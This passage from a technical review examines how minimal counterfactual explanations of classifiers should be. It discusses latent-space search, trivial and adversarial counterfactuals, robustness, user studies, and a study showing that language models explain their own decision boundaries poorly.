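| TokenFlow, initial | 67.2% | 38.8% | 0.227 | 0.776 |
| TokenFlow, refined | 94.0% | 76.1% | 0.253 | 0.768 |

Refining the prompt made the edits more effective but slightly less minimal on both measures. Spyrou and colleagues consider the loss in minimality marginal. It is hard to judge whether they are right, because the results include no score comparing two descriptions of the same frame. GPT-4 may word its descriptions differently each time, so even an unchanged video might score well below 1.

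The new measure also adds little to LPIPS in this experiment. The full results cover 12 combinations of editor and prompt, which make 66 pairs. The two measures agree on which combination is more minimal in 63 pairs and disagree in two, and LPIPS is tied in the remaining one. Description similarity might still separate individual videos that LPIPS does not, but these averages can't show that.

Descriptions also lose detail. Two strangers could both fit "a person in a blue shirt in front of a bookshelf", so an edit could replace someone's face without changing the score much. The instruction to leave out attributes may also fail, because a description can hint at age or gender through clothing, make-up or hairstyle. The method's advantage is that a person can read both descriptions and see what changed, which isn't possible with a latent distance.

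### Testing a score on known counterfactuals

A minimality score is hard to check on photographs because nobody knows what the true counterfactual looks like. In synthetic data, a program creates each image from known variables and noise. Researchers can change one variable, keep the noise and run the program again to get the true counterfactual. They could then test a score in three steps:

1. Create an original image and its true counterfactual.
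2. Create faulty versions of the counterfactual. Some should change the target too little, others should add off-target changes of increasing size, and others should use entirely new noise.
3. Check that the true counterfactual gets the best score and that scores get worse as the faults grow.

CLD might fail the third step, as in the earlier worked example, where a standard 8 scored better than the correct one. Testing against known counterfactuals would show how often this happens with a real encoder. It would also show whether CLD ranks models in the same order as pixel error against the true images.

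Existing studies test generators with synthetic data instead of minimality scores. *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures of a pendulum and a light, whose positions determine the length and position of a shadow. Moving the light should change the shadow but not the pendulum. A predictor read the pendulum's angle from the edited images, and the average error was 0.132 for the paper's method and 0.648 for a similar one without causal links between the variables. On the same test, *Causal-Adapter* has an error of 0.035, or 0.183 without its causal equations. For the length of the shadow, which should change, its error is 0.051. Supplying the true shadow values instead of calculated ones reduces that error to 0.036, so the learned equations account for less than a third of it.

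These tests compare attribute values, so they can detect missing downstream changes and unwanted changes in labelled attributes, but not changes in the rest of the image. The pendulum pictures would be an easy test for a minimality score, because four variables determine almost everything in them and leave little individual detail to lose. Adding an unlabelled background texture would make the test harder and more useful. MorphoMNIST has plenty of individual detail, and a program can produce its true counterfactuals for thickness and brightness, but not for the digit. The 3s and 8s are real handwriting, and nobody recorded how each writer would have written the other digit.

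No one appears to have published a test of this kind for CLD or for description similarity.

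## When the smallest change is a poor explanation

The counterfactual closest to the original can be a poor explanation. When Wachter and colleagues' search works perfectly, it returns the closest counterfactual, which for images is often a picture in which a person can see no change.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's output. Images are prone to this because they contain so many numbers. A 256 by 256 pixel colour image has about 200,000, as Goldwasser and Hooker point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

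Suppose an image consists of 200,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and a classifier multiplies each one by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, can change the score by 200,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 8. A visible patch would need to move 800 numbers from one end of the scale to the other to have the same effect. The Euclidean distance is 1.8 for the invisible change and 28 for the patch, so minimizing it would favour the invisible change. The sum of absolute changes is 800 in both cases, so minimizing it would not favour the invisible change, but it would not favour pixels that form a recognisable shape either.

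An adversarial example is accurate, since the classifier's output does change, and it shows that the classifier is fragile. But it doesn't show which features of the picture led to the original label, which is what the person asking wanted to know. Limiting the number of changed pixels is not a general solution. Goldwasser and Hooker note that this would rule out a simple change in lighting, which alters every pixel.

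The usual remedy is to confine the search to realistic inputs. One way is to accept only examples from the dataset, but the nearest one with a different label may be far from the original input. Another is to search only the images a generative model can produce.

### Searching in latent space

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, describe a simple version of this search:

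1. Encode the original image as a latent code.
2. Decode the code and give the resulting image to the classifier.
3. Move the code a small step in the direction that brings the classifier's output closer to the target probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output is close enough.

Nothing here penalises distance. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops when it reaches the target.

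They compared this method with searches that change pixels directly, turning handwritten 4s into 9s and 9s into 4s. The target probability was 0.5, which is on the decision boundary between inputs that get different labels. The typicality score in the table measures how common each pixel's brightness is among real images of the target class, averaged over all pixels. The original images scored 0.137.

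| Search | Pixels changed | Typicality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no restrictions | 77.5% | 0.098 | 0.3 |
| Pixels, kept within the valid range | 48.7% | 0.111 | 0.4 |
| Pixels, scaled absolute distance | 38.4% | 0.117 | 0.4 |
| Pixels, guided by typical examples | 16.8% | 0.133 | 15.4 |
| Latent space | 24.2% | 0.135 | 1.1 |

The latent search closed the top of a 4 to make a 9, while the simpler pixel searches scattered changes around the digit. The pixel searches altered more pixels but altered each one less, as shown by the smaller colour scale in the paper's pictures of their changes. The share of changed pixels therefore doesn't measure total distance. The latent search's result was somewhat farther from the original image, but people can recognise the change.

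Part of the loss comes from the decoder, which rarely reproduces an image exactly. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, a classifier mistook a 6 for a 0 and gave "6" a probability of 0.15. Encoding and decoding the image alone raised this to 0.27, and the search then raised it to 0.70.

Adding a distance penalty can limit the drift, but the search may then find no counterfactual. Revise, a method that searches in latent space and penalises the sum of the pixel changes, found none for 22% of handwritten digits in a test cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022).

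Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can also hide a model's faults. If a classifier reacts to faint static, a search confined to realistic images will never show the static, and the explanations will make the classifier look more sensible than it is. Altmeyer (2026) warns in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* that focusing narrowly on plausible explanations can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. Altmeyer would put faithfulness first, meaning that explanations should be consistent with how the model behaves.

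### Trivial counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be close and realistic but still uninformative. If a classifier labels a face as smiling, the nearest realistic face with the opposite label is usually the same face without the smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call an explanation trivial if it only exaggerates or removes the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. An engineer looking for faults would learn more if adding sunglasses to a smiling face made the classifier stop labeling it as smiling.

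DiVE searches a latent space whose coordinates are meant to represent separate features. It looks for several counterfactuals at once, penalizing distance from the original and repeated changes to the same features. To get past the trivial answer of changing the smile, it estimates how strongly each coordinate influences the classifier, using the average squared gradient of the log probability. It then divides the coordinates into groups and lets each counterfactual change only one group. The coordinates that represent the smile should fall in the same group, so the other counterfactuals have to change something else.

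Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels faces as young or not. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's answer but not that of a second network trained on far more data. The table compares DiVE with two earlier methods.

| Method | Attributes changed, average | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 18.6% |
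| xGEM+ with DiVE's type of generator | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| DiVE, no groups | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE, coordinates grouped by joint influence | 4.58 | 51.1% |

The method that changed the fewest attributes almost always gave the trivial answer. But changing more attributes was not enough to fix this, since xGEM+ changed the most and did worse than DiVE.

A trivial explanation may also be the right one. If a classifier relies on the smile, as it should, then removing the smile correctly explains its decision. The test defines a non-trivial counterfactual as an image on which the classifier and the better network disagree, so it rewards finding mistakes instead of explaining ordinary decisions. An adversarial example could pass too, because an invisible change might alter the classifier's answer but not the better network's.

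These methods miss a lot even when they are used to find a classifier's faults. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't. They estimated from the resulting bias that 75% of the counterfactuals that changed the classifier's output to "smiling" should also have changed the person's apparent gender. Only 22% did with DiVE, 12% with Progressive Exaggeration and 29% with xGEM+.

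### Just across the boundary

Organisations retrain classifiers as new data arrive, and retraining moves the decision boundary. A minimal counterfactual lies barely past the old boundary, so a small shift can put it back on the wrong side. A larger change makes the counterfactual more likely to remain valid after retraining. Suppose the boundary shifts by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A counterfactual right at the old boundary then fails half the time, one that lies 1 unit past it fails 16% of the time, and one 2 units past it fails 2% of the time.

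This matters most when the explanation is used as advice. A loan applicant who spends a year saving exactly the recommended amount may find that the requirement has gone up. The explanation is still a correct account of the original refusal, because it describes the classifier that made the decision.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested a related kind of fragility. They trained a new network to imitate the original classifier, starting from different random weights, and checked whether counterfactuals that had changed the original's answer also changed the copy's. One experiment used faces with a copyright-style tag that tended to appear with smiles. With their own method, 100% of these counterfactuals also changed the copy's answer, compared with 55.9% for ACE, 14.8% for FastDiME and 12.4% for DiME. These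 three earlier methods all use diffusion models to keep images realistic, so realism alone does not make an explanation robust. Retraining on new data could be a harder test, since the copy learned from the original classifier.

One remedy is to require a higher probability of the target class, so that the counterfactual lies past the decision boundary. When Balasubramanian and colleagues raised the target probability above 0.5, the pixel searches produced less realistic images, while the typicality of the latent search's images stayed fairly stable. Altmeyer also studies more conservative thresholds, but as part of a thesis on what happens when people act on such advice, and finds that minimizing each person's own cost neglects hidden costs that fall on others.

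### Several equally small changes

A search may find several counterfactuals at the same smallest distance, just as the composers could both have been Italian or both French. In *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, Lim, Prade and Richard (2025) measured how often this happens in 12 data sets. They counted only real cases with a different label as counterfactuals and defined distance as the number of features that differ. Cases had at least two nearest counterfactuals on average in every data set, and about six in a chess data set.

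Lim and colleagues break ties between nearest counterfactuals by counterfactual power. If b is one of the nearest counterfactuals to a case a, its power is the number of cases with a different label from b that are at least as close to b as a is. In their example, from a data set about criminal reoffending, a Caucasian man under 25 has a medium risk score. An African woman under 25 and a Caucasian woman over 45 both have low scores, and each differs from him in two features. The first woman has a power of 3 and the second a power of 2, so the first ranks higher. Both comparisons might interest someone checking the scores for bias, but the man can't change any of the features involved.

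The ranking usually produced a single winner in more than 80% of cases. On average, the runner-up's power was at least a fifth lower. Winners also tended to score higher than randomly chosen nearest counterfactuals on measures of how typical and how widely applicable they were. Some of this advantage is built in, because those measures and the power score count cases in the same neighbourhood. More reusable counterfactuals have higher power, but reusability is not obviously a reason for the person receiving the explanation to prefer one. Lim and colleagues have not yet tested the ranking on people.

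Lim and colleagues also checked whether the winners changed the features that determined the label. In artificial data with 20 features, two to six of them relevant, the winners changed less than 60% of the relevant features on average. They take this to mean that the explanations do not focus mainly on relevant features. But if changing one of two relevant features is enough to change the label, a perfect explanation would score only 50%. A better check would measure what share of the features an explanation changes are relevant.

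Instead of choosing one counterfactual, a method can show several, as DiVE does. This suits an engineer who wants a list of possible faults. Someone who wants advice may find one answer easier to use, which is why Lim and colleagues want to show only the best counterfactual.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues argue that existing explainers for images focus too narrowly on image quality and on making the change small. For example, if a classifier places a face right between "smiling" and "serious", a faint combination of unrelated pixels would tip the decision, but a clear change to the mouth alone would be easier to understand. They would therefore prefer an edit that changes few meaningful features to one with the smallest total size. They don't favor large changes in general, because a very different image would mix relevant features with irrelevant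 ones.

They take three requirements from a 1993 paper on expert systems by Swartout and Moore and adapt them to counterfactuals:

- Fidelity: the change is realistic, and the classifier responds strongly to it, not just because of a quirk near one image.
- Understandability: only a few features change, in terms that a person can interpret.
- Sufficiency: the explanations give enough information to act on, which usually means offering several different ones.

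For fidelity, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) searches with a diffusion model and follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which has fewer local irregularities than the original. For understandability, it penalises pixel changes and repeatedly resets parts of the image to their original pixels. For sufficiency, it prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones.

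Unlike minimality, the measure of understandability depends on how concentrated the change is, regardless of its overall size. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average size of the smaller attribute changes to the size of the largest. Changes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 score 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875, and halving them all to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05 gives the same score.

Bender and colleagues also tested whether explanations help repair a classifier that relies on the wrong feature. A simulated user with perfect knowledge looked at the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's errors that retraining removed. Negative values mean errors increased.

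| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 classifier | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Tagged faces, vision transformer | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 |
| Brightness of a square | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Tumours in tissue images | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |

SCE removed the most errors in every task, although its lead on the tissue images was modest. It changed the classifier's answer for only 53% of those images, compared with 93% for DiME. The scores for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency cover only successful changes. The paper ranks SCE first in five of six settings for counterfactuals that carry over to the copied classifier. Strictly, it was first in four, but in one of the other two, ACE had changed the answer for only 3.4% of the images.

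Limiting edits still helped SCE, so these results do not show that explainers should stop doing it. When Bender and colleagues took out the parts of SCE that limit changes to the image, the share of errors removed in the square task fell from 93.4% to 68.7%. Smoothing mattered even more, because without it the method changed the classifier's answer for only 2% of the images.

### Evidence from people

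A simulated user can't show what real people understand. According to a survey that Delaney and colleagues cite, only about 7% of papers on counterfactual explanations test competing methods on users.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used an online game to compare two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a hidden rule determined whether the pack grew or shrank. Plant 2 helped only alongside one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second of the 12 rounds, players learned which choices would have produced better results. One group saw the better choices closest to their own. The other saw "plausible" ones, which had to come from the data used to train the program that set the growth rate.

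Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible suggestions to help more. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, of whom 40 had seen the closest suggestions and 34 the plausible ones. The group with the closest suggestions ended up with larger packs, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two rounds, at about 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they decided, how useful they found the suggestions or how well they could identify the plants that mattered.

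The exclusions weaken the result a little. They removed 10 people from one group and 16 from the other, and one ground for exclusion, repeating the same choice without improving, depends on performance. A larger problem is that the "plausible" suggestions were no more realistic than the others. The training data were a random sample from a set that contained every combination of plants equally often, so the plausibility restriction made suggestions more distant without making them more lifelike. The study is therefore evidence that closer suggestions help beginners learn an unfamiliar rule, but it provides little evidence on whether more realistic suggestions would be better in a familiar setting, even if they were more distant.

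In two studies, Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit handwritten digits and simple sketches that a classifier had mislabelled, to show what would have changed the label. They compared these human-made explanations with the output of four programs, including Revise and the search method of Wachter and colleagues. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal ones, and their edits brought the image closer to a typical example of the other class.

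This shows what people produce, which may differ from what helps them most. The participants also couldn't see where the classifier's boundary lay, and someone who wants to be sure that a 4 will no longer pass for a 9 has good reason to change it more than necessary. A program doesn't need that margin, because it can query the classifier and stop as soon as the label changes.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Players learning the game's numerical rule could more easily see what to adjust when the suggestion was close to their own choice, while someone correcting a drawing needs a change large enough to see. The ratings that Liedeker and colleagues collected in 2026 also don't support a general rule that closer is better, since they were hardly related to distance across all their explanations.

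### Language models explaining their own decisions

People can also ask a language model to explain its own predictions, for example by asking what would have had to be different for it to predict a low risk of heart disease instead of a high one. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are minimal and whether they are valid, meaning that the model does give the other prediction for the changed input.

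They used three prediction tasks with few possible inputs:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers asked each model for a prediction on every input, each in a separate conversation. This gave them the model's complete decision boundary, so they could check whether an explanation was valid and find the closest input that would have changed the prediction.

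Gower's distance divides each feature's change by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, and the smallest change that flips the prediction is a bachelor's degree, five steps up an education scale with a range of 23. Age stays the same, so the distance is (5/23 + 0)/2 = 0.109. If the model's explanation instead changes the education to a master's degree and the age to 40, the distance is (6/23 + 10/79)/2 = 0.194, where 79 is the range of ages. The excess distance is the difference, 0.085. An excess of 0 means the explanation is minimal, and an excess of 1 would equal a change across the full range of every feature.

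Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked each model for a change that would alter the prediction. In a separate request, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how they would measure distance. The table shows the results averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Valid, any change | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
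|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When not asked for the smallest change, the models usually gave valid explanations that went far past the boundary. For example, when asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest possible house 46% of the time, which is correct but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, so most of their explanations were false. They found an exact minimum in 3% of cases when not asked for the smallest change and 15% when asked.

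The excess distances for the second request are low partly because the average includes only valid explanations. A tiny edit is valid only if the original input was already near the boundary, and then it can't overshoot by much.

Several checks suggest that the set-up did not cause the failure. The pattern held for Llama 3.3 70B with three other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of each request. Unstable predictions were not the cause either, since 91.4% of the model's invalid explanations stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic was also not the main obstacle for the strongest models. o3 picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials, yet only 32–50% of its minimal explanations were valid.

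The models seem to lack a way to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning on the house-price task. The model compared distances correctly, but its reasoning never included its own prediction for the changed house and often referred to the boundary of some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

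The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so these percentages may not describe current models. Among the seven, however, neither greater general ability nor extra reasoning clearly improved the results. Users can check validity by giving the changed input to the model in a new conversation. Checking minimality takes many more queries, because users must show that no closer input would also have changed the answer.
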